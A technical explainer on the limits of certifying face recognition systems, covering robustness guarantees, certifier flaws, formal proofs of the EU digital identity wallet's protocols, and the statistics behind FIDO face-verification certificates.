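The formula is of little use unless L is known to be small. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L. A ReLU unit never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. The constant of a layer's weights is their spectral norm, the largest factor by which they can lengthen a vector. If each of twenty layers might double a distance, the bound is just over a million, which would shrink a radius of 0.52 to almost nothing. The network's true constant may be much lower, but nobody can rely on that without a proof.

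Designers therefore restrict each layer to a constant of at most 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which turn arrows without lengthening them. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Some designers add a penalty during training, but this makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so it doesn't strictly enforce the limit. Others compute the weights with a formula whose results are always permitted, or restrict each training step so that the weights never leave the permitted set. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses a penalty, checking for violations at randomly sampled points near the training pictures. This can encourage a limit but cannot prove that it holds between the sampled points.

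Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary classifier with a Lipschitz-limited one on the same small picture. The ordinary network's top score led by a wide margin, 10.2, yet changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The limited network's answer was guaranteed to stay the same for changes up to about 0.24.

A small constant alone doesn't give large radii. Paik and colleagues found that applying a training method to typical face recognition systems left the radii very small, and they proposed an alternative method that produced larger ones. The radii were probably small because they are proportional to the length of the embeddings, and the usual training for face networks rewards only an embedding's direction.

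The Lipschitz limit seems to reduce accuracy considerably. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group at Hanyang University in South Korea, tested the released network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the network accepted 83.97% of genuine pairs, while leading networks without the limit accept well over 99%. The limit doesn't explain the whole gap, because the released network is a custom design with only 22 layers, built as a proof of concept. But it refused about 16% of genuine pairs, and NIST's guidelines allow only 1%, at a false match rate ten times lower.

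Networks hardened by adversarial training, in which developers train on attacked pictures, did worse. Four of them accepted between 13% and 52% of genuine pairs at the same false accept rate, and they have no guarantee. Their developers used a different training collection, so this comparison isn't like for like either.

Kim and colleagues also measured the released network at the lower threshold that gave the best overall accuracy. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to hypothetical pairs whose embeddings have length 2.

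| | Threshold 0.231 | Threshold 0.165 |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Genuine pairs accepted | 83.97% | 94.80% |
| Radius for an accepted pair at 60 degrees | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Radius for a refused pair at 90 degrees | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Lowering the threshold makes refusals easier to overturn, and acceptances harder. This weakens security in two ways. The system accepts more impostors without any alteration, and those it still refuses need a smaller alteration to be accepted.

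Better designs may reduce this drawback. *LipNeXt*, a 1-Lipschitz design from 2026, extends the method to networks with billions of parameters and reports the best results so far on several collections of small pictures. Those results are for classification, so the gains may not carry over to face recognition. Many current image networks use attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with guaranteed radii comparable to those of older designs.

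### Adding noise instead

Randomized smoothing does not require a special network. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs them all through an existing network and combines the results. A small change to the picture has little effect on the combined result, because the possible noisy copies of the altered picture largely overlap with those of the original.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies this to embeddings. Its theorem uses a score S, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely the embeddings of noisy copies resemble the embedding of the clean picture. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker changes the picture by at most ε, the cosine similarity between the smoothed embeddings before and after the attack is at least

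2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With S at 0.95 and σ at 0.5, the similarity stays above 0.5 for any change up to 0.49.

That is close to the radius of 0.52 in the earlier example, but a similarity of 0.5 allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees. The woman's selfie had a margin of only 15 degrees, which requires a similarity of at least 0.966. To guarantee this for changes up to 0.52 with the same noise, S would have to be 0.9992. Noise with σ at 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 of the 256 levels, which would obscure most of a face. It's hard to see how a network could produce nearly identical embeddings from such pictures and still tell people apart.

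The guarantee is also statistical, because the operator estimates S from a finite sample of noisy copies. It holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and raising that confidence takes more copies. The smoothed embedding is itself an average that the operator can only approximate. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a single run per picture, and its guarantee involves no sampling. But smoothing works with an already trained network, even one whose internals are secret.

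### Certifiers that were wrong

Certifiers, the programs that compute the guaranteed radius, have had bugs too. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference certifier for GloRo, a well-known family of Lipschitz-limited classifiers. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a network as robust to changes of up to 1.58 on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, but adversarial examples existed within that distance for nearly all of the digits.

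One source of error was the power method, a standard shortcut for calculating the spectral norm. It starts with an arbitrary arrow, applies the weights repeatedly and measures how much the arrow grows. If the weights triple lengths in one direction and leave them unchanged in another, the true norm is 3. Starting halfway between the two directions, the method gives 2.24 at first, then 2.98, and approaches 3 from below. A program that stops early therefore underestimates L. Because the radius is the margin divided by L, stopping at 2.24 makes the radius 34% too large.

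A sound certifier has to approach the norm from above. Gram iteration, which Brau and colleagues also describe, gives 3.16 and then 3.01 for the same weights. Stopping early then makes the radius slightly too small, which is safe.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs written in it, and proved that the certifier meets its specification. They could write the specification because it concerns only numbers. It requires that if the certifier certifies an output, no input within the given distance leads to a different class.

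This proof assumed exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding enters twice, once when the network runs and again when the certifier calculates. Murray shows that the slack in the method's conservative bounds does not absorb the rounding errors from the network's own execution. Certifying a face network would also require accounting for rounding, since the certifier has to establish that L is at most 1 and then calculate a length and an angle.

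### A stable decision can be wrong

Even with all these errors fixed, the theorem would guarantee only that an altered picture gets the same decision as the original, and that decision may be wrong. Brau and colleagues stress that a classifier that is confidently wrong about a picture is guaranteed to stay wrong about every picture nearby. In a face check, a fraudster might steal the passport of a man who looks like him. If the embedding of the fraudster's selfie has length 2 and lies 45 degrees from the portrait's, the system accepts him with the same guaranteed radius of 0.52 as the rightful owner.

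An extreme case is a network that maps every picture to the same embedding. It is 1-Lipschitz because it never increases the distance between two pictures, but it accepts everyone.

Researchers guard against such empty guarantees by reporting certified robust accuracy, the share of test samples on which the network is correct and the guaranteed radius is at least a chosen size. Someone has to label each sample with the correct answer, so the result is a measurement on a particular set of pictures, even though each radius comes from a proof.

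A network can also satisfy the theorem and still fail against attacks that the theorem does not cover. Kim and colleagues got the released network to match artificial faces to real people. The guarantee covers only slight alterations of a photograph that the network has refused, and their pictures were not alterations of that kind.

The theorem also covers only changes to the cropped picture that the network receives, not changes to the original photograph. Before the network runs, software on the phone finds the face, rotates and crops it, and shrinks the result to 112 by 112 pixels. If a tiny change to the photograph shifts the crop by one pixel, and this alters the pixel values by ten levels on average, the network's input moves by about 7.6, nearly fifteen times the radius in the example. Face-finding software usually contains a network of its own, which would need its own proof.

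A larger radius would help with some of this, but only up to a point. Suppose the photographs of two men are 40 apart, so the picture halfway between them is 20 from each. A system that compares both with the first man's passport should accept his photograph and refuse the other man's. It cannot guarantee both decisions for every change up to 20, because it would have to both accept and refuse the halfway picture. No distance in pixels separates all pictures of one person from all pictures of everybody else, since two photographs of the same man in different light may be further apart than a photograph of him and one of his brother.

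Faster verifiers do not help with the requirement people care about, that both pictures show the same person, because a verifier cannot check a requirement until someone writes it as a formula.

### Attempts to specify more

One approach uses a generative model to define the changes that a system should tolerate. The model produces a face from a list of numbers, and shifting those numbers in certain directions might add a smile, turn the head or change the lighting. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* models identity-preserving changes in this way, limits their direction and size, and searches for those that make a face network fail to recognise the person. A prover could try to show that no such failure exists within the same limits.

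This is a clear improvement on pixel distance, because a smile is a change that real users make. But the specification now contains another learned component, the generator. The proof would cover every face that the generator can produce within the limits, and people would have to check whether those faces still show the same person and whether the generator can produce the users' faces at all. If its training data included few people with facial scars, the proof would not cover them. The proof could also be limited to very small changes. If a move of 1 in the generator's list of numbers can change the picture by 50, the radius of 0.52 shrinks to about 0.01 in the list.

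A language model could also draft the specification. It could turn a sentence such as "glasses must not change the decision" into a formula, doing some of the translation between specialists that the CERN engineers found slow. This could work well for rules about thresholds, retries or the order of checks, and an engineer could review the result. But the formula for the sentence about glasses needs a term that is true of exactly those pairs of pictures that differ by a pair of glasses, and a language model is no more able than an engineer to write that term over pixels. It could use an image model to judge the pictures, but the proof would then establish only that the face network agrees with the image model. If both had learned to confuse the same two sisters, the proof would still succeed.

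The most promising approach is to specify a probability rather than try to cover every possible picture. "At most 1 in 10,000 impostor pairs is accepted" is either true or false once somebody has fixed the population of pairs. This kind of specification also combines well with a robustness proof. If a tester draws 30,000 independent impostor pairs and the system refuses every one with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 such pairs could be turned into an acceptance by any change smaller than 0.5. This treats which people turn up as random, which is reasonable, and allows for the worst case in the pixels, which an attacker may alter.

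The weak point is the assumption that the tested pairs represent those the service will see. Independent pairs require different people in each, so 30,000 pairs require 60,000 volunteers, who must resemble the people who will use the service. A fraudster who picks the best match among several stolen passports presents pairs from a population that the tester never sampled. The service may also change its cameras or attract older customers, and the conclusion would then apply to a population that no longer exists. These problems are common in laboratory testing, and the proof about pixels does not remove them.

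AI has made proofs much easier to produce. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of difficult theorems, and an AI coding assistant helped build the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. A team could probably use AI today to write a face certifier, along with proofs of its formula and of the program that applies it. A proof checker would catch any false step, but it would accept a valid proof about the wrong distance, the wrong picture or a radius too small to matter. Somebody who understands the service would still have to read the theorem and decide whether the cropped picture is the right place to start, whether 0.5 is enough, and which people the test pairs should represent.

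## The European identity wallet: proofs for the protocol, tests for the face check

The European Union's Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app for proving who you are and sharing official documents. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), it will hold digital versions of identity cards, driving licences and education records, and its use will be voluntary. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 countries had done so. A Latvian official told the broadcaster LSM in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and the wallet is now more likely to arrive in the first half of 2027.

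The messages between the wallet on a phone and a website follow written rules, so researchers can state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do and prove that the rules prevent it. If a country uses a face check to sign people up for the wallet, assessors can only test it, because no formula defines when two face images show the same person.

### How a credential reaches a website

An issuer, such as a government office, signs a list of claims about a person, such as her name and date of birth. The signed list is called a credential. Her wallet stores it and presents it to a verifier, such as a bank. *Security analysis of the German EUDI-Wallet* (2025) notes that every EU wallet must support the two protocols that govern these exchanges, OpenID for Verifiable Credential Issuance and OpenID for Verifiable Presentations.

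A thief could copy a signed list, so the issuer also ties it to a key. The wallet creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which the issuer writes into the credential. To identify the woman, the bank sends her wallet a nonce, a random number used once. The wallet replies with a presentation that contains the credential, the nonce and the bank's web address, and signs it with the private key.

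Suppose a fraudulent shop asks the woman to prove her age, then forwards her presentation to the bank, hoping to log in as her. The shop may have obtained a nonce from the bank beforehand and passed it to her. The bank still refuses, because her wallet addressed the presentation to the shop. If the shop changes the address, the signature no longer matches.

### What the attacker can do, and what he must not achieve

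*OpenID for Verifiable Credentials* (Hauck, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, analyses the two protocols together. It uses the Web Infrastructure Model, a mathematical description of browsers, servers and the messages between them.

The attacker in this model can read all network traffic, send messages under a false sender address, and take over other participants and learn everything they hold. The model treats cryptography as perfect, so the attacker can't decrypt a message or forge a signature without the key. Hauck examined the specifications rather than any code, so a programming error in a real wallet could still let an attacker in.

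His main property for presentations is that an attacker cannot log in to an honest verifier as an honest user. When a verifier logs somebody in, it gives her browser a secret token n, and whoever holds the token is logged in. The property is that in every possible run of the system, for every token n that an honest verifier has created for an honest user,

n ∉ d(S(attacker))

S(attacker) is everything the attacker has collected so far, and d(…) is everything he can compute from it. The issuer, the user's browser and all her wallets must be honest. If a login starts on one device and finishes on another, her wallet must also have checked that she started it.

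Hauck proves this by ruling out the attacker's options one at a time. The verifier creates a token only after receiving a valid presentation, and no honest party leaks the token, so the attacker needs the verifier to accept a presentation in the woman's name during his own session. He can't make one himself because he would need her private key, and Hauck proves separately that the attacker can't get a credential in her name with a key of his own. The attacker also can't intercept a presentation, because it travels encrypted between honest parties.

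He could still trick her wallet into making a presentation for him. If he replaces the bank's return address with his own, the wallet names him as the recipient and the bank refuses the presentation. If he keeps the bank's address, the presentation goes straight to the bank, and on a single device the login can finish only in her browser.

### The flaws, and the perfect user

The argument fails when a login involves two devices. A customer might open the bank's page on a laptop and scan a QR code with the phone that holds her wallet. An attacker can open the page on his own laptop and send her the code with a message about a parcel. She scans it and approves. Her wallet sends a correct presentation to the real bank, and the bank logs in the attacker's laptop because that laptop started the session.

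This attack was already known, and Hauck reports that nobody had found a practical fix that could be proved to work. He therefore assumed a "perfect user" in the model, who remembers every login she has started and rejects all others, and the theorem holds under that assumption. But he says that relying on users' attention is not good practice, since the user is often the weakest link.

He found five attacks that work when users are less careful, two on presentation and three on issuance. In one of the issuance attacks, a malicious app registers itself as a wallet on the victim's phone. When the issuer sends her a credential offer, the phone prompts her to choose an app to open it, and she picks the malicious one. The app prompts her for the PIN that the issuer sent separately, and the attacker enters the offer and the PIN into a genuine wallet on his own phone. The attacker then has a credential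 in her name, tied to his key. Checking that the wallet is genuine doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker receives the credential in a genuine wallet.

The modelling also exposed an ambiguity in the presentation protocol. In some logins, the verifier sends back a link with a code that completes the login, and the specification didn't make clear that this code had to be tied to the browser that started it. If a developer left out this link between code and browser, an attacker could send his own link to a victim and log her in to his account, where she might upload private documents. Some of the specification's authors agreed at a workshop that the code had to be tied to the browser.

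Linker (2023), in *Formal Analysis*, found a flaw in a draft for presenting credentials over Bluetooth and proposed two changes. The draft did not tie messages closely enough to the Bluetooth connection that carried them, so an interceptor could obtain presentations meant for someone else.

The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the protocols, accepted most of this as fair. Its *Formal Security Analysis of OpenID for Verifiable Credentials* (2024) reports that Hauck confirmed the security of logins on a single device and that the foundation's working group took his feedback into account. The Stuttgart institute then analysed a newer arrangement, in which the browser and the phone's operating system pass requests to the wallet through the Digital Credentials API. Heenan's *Report on Model and Security Properties OID4VP+DC API* (2025) lists two issues that the researchers identified while building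 the model. They finished the proof in July, and Hodges (2025) wrote in *DCP WG to Accept* that "no material security issues were identified".

The new proof establishes "claims unforgeability". According to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF receives security analysis of OpenID for Verifiable Presentations* (2025), this means that attackers cannot trick an honest verifier into accepting false claims about a genuine user with an honest wallet as if they came from a legitimate issuer. The proof does not cover malicious scripts on the verifier's website or faulty cryptographic code.

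The new arrangement may also make security depend less on the user's vigilance. Germany's interior ministry (BMI) argues in *Sitzungsübergreifende Sicherheitslücken erkennen und beheben* that only integration with the browser and operating system can solve security problems that arise across sessions. For now, these problems persist in at least one national design. *Security analysis of the German EUDI-Wallet*, an informal study without a full proof, finds that one of the design's three security properties, session integrity, holds only if the user is vigilant. Hauck defines session integrity as meaning that the user wanted to log in and ends up logged in as herself.

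### Binding the wallet to a person

All of these results assume that the issuer has already worked out who the applicant is. In Hauck's model, a function called ownerOfID assigns every identity to one browser, so the right person owns each identity by definition. The issuer then recognises the user by that identity's password.

A real issuer has no such function. Suppose a fraudster steals the woman's passport, signs up for a wallet in her name and gets past a face check. The issuer signs a genuine credential that contains her name and his public key. Every step of the protocol then works as designed. His wallet signs with the right key, the nonce and the address are correct, and the bank logs him in as her. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumption about ownership was already false. The damage could also extend beyond her bank account, since he can use the credential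 at any service that accepts it until the issuer revokes it.

Hauck had good reason to leave this step out, because a proof about messages has to take some starting conditions as given. W3C (2026), the web's main standards body, draws a similar boundary in its threat model for digital credentials, which concentrates on how people present them.

A country can avoid a remote face check at sign-up. The amended eIDAS regulation, the EU law behind the wallet, lets people enrol with an existing electronic identity at the assurance level "high". For example, a German citizen can hold an identity card to the phone and enter its PIN. The law also accepts an electronic identity at the lower level, "substantial", if extra remote procedures bring the process up to "high". Those procedures could include a learned face check, for which the applicant photographs a passport and takes a selfie.

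Face checks may also matter later, when somebody uses the wallet. The final presentation standard from the OpenID Foundation (2025) defines holder binding as the ability to prove legitimate possession of a credential. A private key proves that the right phone is present, but not who is holding it. If the woman gives her brother her phone and PIN, he can log in as her without breaking any rule of the protocol. *OpenID4VCs*, a working-group note, lists biometric binding as an alternative to keys. In slides from 2023, Bastian was sceptical of biometric checks on the phone because of weak sensors and unknown false accept and false reject rates. He also noted that regulators still preferred PINs.

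### How the EU certifies wallets

The amended regulation requires conformity assessment bodies, designated by each member state, to certify both the wallet and the electronic identification scheme behind it. The scheme includes enrolment, so assessors must examine that as well as the app. A certificate lasts up to five years, provided the wallet is assessed for vulnerabilities every two years. Until a common European cybersecurity scheme is ready, countries run national schemes under Implementing Regulation 2024/2981. In December 2026 the Commission was still developing certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic.

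The rules on faces are much less precise than Hauck's property. A 2015 implementing regulation defines the level "high" and describes one route in which the issuer compares one or more of the applicant's physical characteristics with an authoritative source, such as an official photograph. It sets no maximum false accept rate and requires no test with masks or injected video, so the assessor must judge whether a face check is good enough. A separate European standard for identity proofing, ETSI TS 119 461, gives more detailed requirements.

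Even the cryptographic parts may lack clear security objectives to verify them against. In *Comments on and recommendations for the German EUDI wallet architecture*, Verheul (2025) objected that the German design did not state verifiable security objectives. If he is right, an assessor could confirm that the wallet matches its design without establishing what the design protects against.

### Combining proofs with tests

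An assessor of a wallet may therefore have a proof for the protocol, test results for the face check and a manufacturer's assurance about the chip that stores the keys. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for combining such evidence. Its examples are a car and a drone, but the arithmetic would be the same for a wallet.

The method begins with a contract for each component, which requires the component to deliver a guarantee whenever an assumption holds. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence that a contract holds: a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, a statistical test in simulation, or the user's explicit assumption that it holds. It records which evidence supports which part of the final result.

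The car has an automatic braking system that must keep it more than 5 metres from the car in front.

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence | Holds in at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance sensors | distance correct to within 0.1 metres | proof for some conditions, simulation for the rest | 95.59% of cases |
| Speedometer | speed correct | assumed | 100% |
| Control software | full braking whenever the measured distance is too short | proof | 100% |
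| Brakes | full braking cuts the speed by a fixed amount | assumed | 99% |

Three sensors measure the distance, and the system uses the middle of their three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy in clear weather. The third sensor, a camera with a learned component, has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the middle reading must be too, however wrong the camera is. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the sensors report 19.95, 20.05 and 31, the system uses 20.05.

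That proof covers 35% of the situations, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their computing time on the other 65%. In eight hours they ran 3,643 usable simulations, and the distance was wrong in 197 of them. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that the sensors are accurate in at least 93.34% of the situations outside the proof. Including the proved situations raised that minimum to 95.59% of all situations.

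To get a figure for the whole car, the tool adds up the possible failures:

4.41% (sensors) + 0% (speedometer) + 0% (software) + 1% (brakes) = 5.41%

The car therefore keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. This figure is cautious because it assumes the sensors and brakes never fail on the same occasion, and because a wrong distance estimate doesn't always lead to a dangerous approach. The confidence drops slightly, to 99.8%, because the sensor and brake figures both have to be right. When Vin and colleagues tested the sensors in all conditions without using the makers' guarantees, eight hours of simulation gave a lower bound of only 91.55%. The combined method exceeded that within 15 minutes.

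The sum also shows how far proof can raise the guarantee. When two components must both work, the guarantee is p₁ + p₂ − 100%, which cannot exceed p₁ because p₂ is at most 100%. If somebody proved that the brakes always work, the car's guarantee would rise only to 95.59%. The control software already has a perfect score, so further proof about it would not help. More simulation would help a little, but the sensors passed only 96.43% of the sampled cases, so any further improvement would require better sensors.

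The drone must fly along a wall without getting too close to the wall or the ground. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the situations, and eight hours of work supported a guarantee of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing alone. Vin and colleagues wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote proofs of similar difficulty in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

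Both examples are simplified. The car's "learned" camera has no trained network and returns the true distance plus random noise. The makers' guarantees are assumptions, and the test results apply only to the simulator. The examples are good evidence that the method combines different kinds of evidence correctly, but not that a real learned component would perform well.

### The same sum for a wallet

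Suppose a laboratory stages 3,000 independent attempts to enrol under a false identity, and the face check stops them all. The laboratory can then say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such attempts succeed. Suppose also that the phone's maker vouches that at most 0.05% of attempts to extract a key succeed, and treat the protocol as proved, so that it adds no risk. An impostor who tries both ways then succeeds at most 0 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15% of the time, so the wallet stops at least 99.85% of impostors. This figure depends on the protocol proof, but the proof can't raise it above the 99.9% that the face test supports.

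Keeping the protocol proof and the face test separate saves work, because a change that invalidates one leaves the other valid. The laboratory has to repeat the 3,000 attempts if the vendor retrains its face network, and the researchers have to redo the proof if the OpenID Foundation revises the protocol.

Vin and colleagues could also average over proved and tested situations, because nobody controls the weather. The wallet lacks this advantage because a fraudster can choose how to enrol, and he will choose the selfie if it is easier to fool. So if a country enrolled 90% of its users by chip and PIN and 10% by selfie, it couldn't count the face check as only a tenth of the risk.

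## The FIDO certificate for face verification

Unlike the EU's rules for enrolling wallet users, the FIDO Alliance's biometric requirements set maximum rates at which a face check may accept the wrong person, refuse the right one or accept a mask. An independent laboratory tests each product on volunteers. Version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, is in force, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation*.

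The certificate covers comparing a selfie with the portrait from an identity document and detecting presentation attacks. A separate certificate covers checking whether the document is genuine.

### The limits and the test

Vendors can apply at Level 1 or Level 2. The rates count whole transactions, each of which may include several selfies. IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of presentation attacks in which the whole system accepts the attacker as the victim.

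| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 100 |
| False accept rate (FAR) | below 1% | below 1 in 3,000 |
| False reject rate (FRR), portrait photographed from the document | below 7% | below 7% |
| FRR, portrait read from the document's chip | below 7% | below 5% |
| People in the attack test | 15 | 15 |
| IAPAR for each type of attack | at most 7% | at most 7% |
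| IAPAR for all attacks together | at most 4% | at most 4% |

Even Level 2 is looser than NIST's standard, which allows 1 false match in 10,000 and 1 false non-match in 100, though NIST's limits apply to single comparisons.

Each volunteer brings a passport or another document that the product supports, and the laboratory takes the portrait from it. The volunteer then goes through the face check ten times, with changes in lighting, pose and expression. The laboratory measures false accepts later, without the volunteers, by comparing each person's stored selfies with every other volunteer's portrait. At the Level 1 minimum of 25 people, this gives 25 × 10 = 250 genuine transactions and 25 × 24 × 10 = 6,000 impostor transactions. The Level 2 minimum of 100 people gives 1,000 and 99,000.

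These conditions favour the product, so the measured FRR is no substitute for a field test. The volunteers are all adults, they can practise beforehand, and the rules require them to be motivated to succeed. The laboratory should leave out identical twins. It also photographs the documents itself, with at least 90 pixels between the eyes, whereas someone opening a bank account photographs their own passport at home.

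For the attack test, the laboratory chooses 14 types of attack that need little expertise, and it must tailor four of them to the product's technology. For each type, it prepares one object, such as a mask or printout, for each of 15 people. It then presents each of these 210 objects to the product ten times. The product may accept at most 10 of the 150 attacks of any one type, and at most 84 of all 2,100.

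A vendor can also ask for a test of differences between demographic groups. The test needs 245 volunteers, and to pass, a product's FRR must be below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three bands of skin tone. The FIDO Alliance chose 6% because each group may have only about 50 people, and simulations showed that a stricter benchmark would too often flag a group by chance. The test compares each group with the benchmark, not with the other groups, so a product that wrongly rejects 0.5% of young people and 5% of older people could pass. The test also doesn't measure false accepts, so it wouldn't reveal that a product often confuses older women with one another.

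The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* presents bias assessment as a benefit of the certificate and does not mention that the test is optional. The public entries for certified face products give no results by group.

### How many people it takes

A laboratory that sees no false accepts cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The upper limit at confidence c is the value of p at which this chance falls to 1 − c:

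p = −ln(1 − c) / n

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.00, so the limit is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of 3. At 80% confidence it is 1.61/n.

Here n is the number of pairs of people. Among 25 people there are 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. The laboratory runs many more than 300 comparisons, but the extra ones reuse the same pairs of people, so they do not count toward n.

| People | Pairs | Limit at 80% confidence | Limit at 95% confidence | FIDO's limit |
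|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 1 in 186 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 in 3,080 | 1 in 1,650 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 245 | 29,890 | 1 in 18,600 | 1 in 9,980 | 1 in 10,000 |

The FIDO Alliance uses 80% confidence for all three limits. With 25 or 245 people, a test without errors would also meet, or very nearly meet, the limit at 95% confidence. With 100 people it would not, and a laboratory would need 135 people to support the limit of 1 in 3,000 at 95%. The requirements are hard to follow on this point because one table gives the 95% formula but lists 80% results for 25 and 100 people, one of them with a misplaced decimal point.

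At 80% confidence, a product with a true FAR of exactly 1 in 3,000 would get through the test without a false accept about one time in five. At 95%, it would do so one time in twenty. The FIDO Alliance argues that vendors design for a much lower rate than the limit because they don't want to fail by bad luck. That is plausible, and a poor product has little chance of passing at either confidence level. With a true rate of 1 in 1,000, it would avoid false accepts in fewer than 1% of Level 2 tests. But for products near the limit, the lower confidence level shifts risk from vendors to their customers.

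The same formula explains the FRR limit at Level 1. If the product rejects none of 25 people, the upper bound on its FRR at 80% confidence is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the permitted 7%. The calculation uses the number of people rather than their 250 transactions because ten selfies of one person, compared with the same old portrait, tend to fail together.

### Pairs that share a person

The formula assumes independent trials, but each of the 100 volunteers at Level 2 appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so one unusual face can cause a cluster of false accepts.

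Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, show how much this matters. For G people, the variance of the measured FAR is

2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

where V is the variance of the result for one pair, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. If pairs were independent, C would be 0 and only the first term would remain. With 100 people, C counts 196 times as heavily as V. So if C is just 1% of V, the variance almost triples, and the 4,950 pairs carry only as much information as about 1,670 independent ones. At the cautious extreme, 100 people form only 50 pairs in which nobody appears twice. If the laboratory counted only those, a test without errors would support a limit of about 3.2% at 80% confidence, roughly a hundred times looser than 1 in 3,000.

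When a product makes at least one false accept, the laboratory uses bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data. With 100 people and ten transactions each, it works like this:

1. The program draws 100 volunteers at random from the 100, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each volunteer drawn, it draws 99 portraits of other people in the same way.
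3. It also draws ten of that volunteer's transactions in the same way.
4. It calculates the FAR for the resulting set.

The program repeats this at least 1,000 times and finds the value that 80% of the results fall below. The product passes if that value is under the limit. When most of the false accepts come from one man's selfies, the FAR is high in resamples that include him twice and low in resamples that leave him out. This spreads out the results and makes it harder for the product to pass.

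The FIDO Alliance simulated the method with 245 people and 298,900 comparisons. A product could make up to 23 false accepts and still meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 at 80% confidence, or up to 17 at 95%. But the simulation distributed the errors randomly over all the comparisons, which removed the clustering that made bootstrapping necessary.

The procedure probably still understates the uncertainty. It closely resembles the two-level bootstrap, which Fogliato and colleagues found gave intervals for the FAR that were too narrow at every error rate they tried. In one simulation with two equally accurate algorithms, that method could have led a tester to conclude that one was worse. A likely reason the intervals are too narrow is that each person supplies both selfies and a portrait. A resample can leave out a man's selfies but still compare other people's selfies with his portrait, so it never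 shows what the result would have been without him. Fogliato and colleagues advise against the two-level bootstrap and recommend the Wilson interval, adjusted for comparisons that share a person. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) includes a similar warning about bootstraps that resample pairs instead of people.

A FIDO pass therefore probably provides less than 80% confidence, although nobody can say how much less without the test data.

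### Reading iProov's certificate

iProov (2024), a British vendor, announced on 6 June 2024 that its product Dynamic Liveness was the first to earn the face certificate. The certificate itself, which the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued on 24 July, gives 27 June as the date of the laboratory's evaluation, three weeks after the announcement. It is a Level 1 certificate for portraits photographed from passports and driving licences. The laboratory, Ingenium Biometrics, measured a FAR of 0.021%, an FRR of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0.00%.

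The results are far better than Level 1 requires. The product refused 0.14% of genuine transactions, or about one in 700, and the limit is one in 14. If 0.14% is a simple proportion, the laboratory must have run at least 690 genuine transactions, well above the minimum of 250. The certificate is good evidence that this product worked very well on cooperative volunteers in the laboratory.

iProov's certificate leaves out several things a customer would need to judge how far to trust the numbers. It does not give the number of volunteers, a confidence interval or the threshold. Under the certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024), a certificate should also include the software version and the test environment, but iProov's has neither. It cites version 1.4 of the policy, which is probably a clerical error, because the policy has covered face verification only since version 1.5.

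The public list of certified products, kept by the FIDO Alliance, supplies the missing software version, 9.0.3. In September 2026 it included face products from five vendors:

| Vendor | Level | FAR | FRR | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 1 | 0.33% | 3.60% | 1.05% |
| Candour | 1 | 0.00% | 4.40% | 1.76% |
| iProov | 1 | 0.021% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Northern Point | 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.11% and 0.36% for two groups of attacks |
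| Veriff | 2 | 0.001% | 0.81% | 0.90% |

Ranking these products by FAR would be a mistake. It would put Candour and Northern Point ahead of Veriff, but if their laboratories tested the minimum of 25 people, a result of 0.00% is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.54%, even at 80% confidence. One false accept in 99,000 impostor transactions would give Veriff's 0.001%, so that figure probably rests on far more data. Northern Point's measured FRR is 0.00%, but the true rate could likewise be 6.4%.

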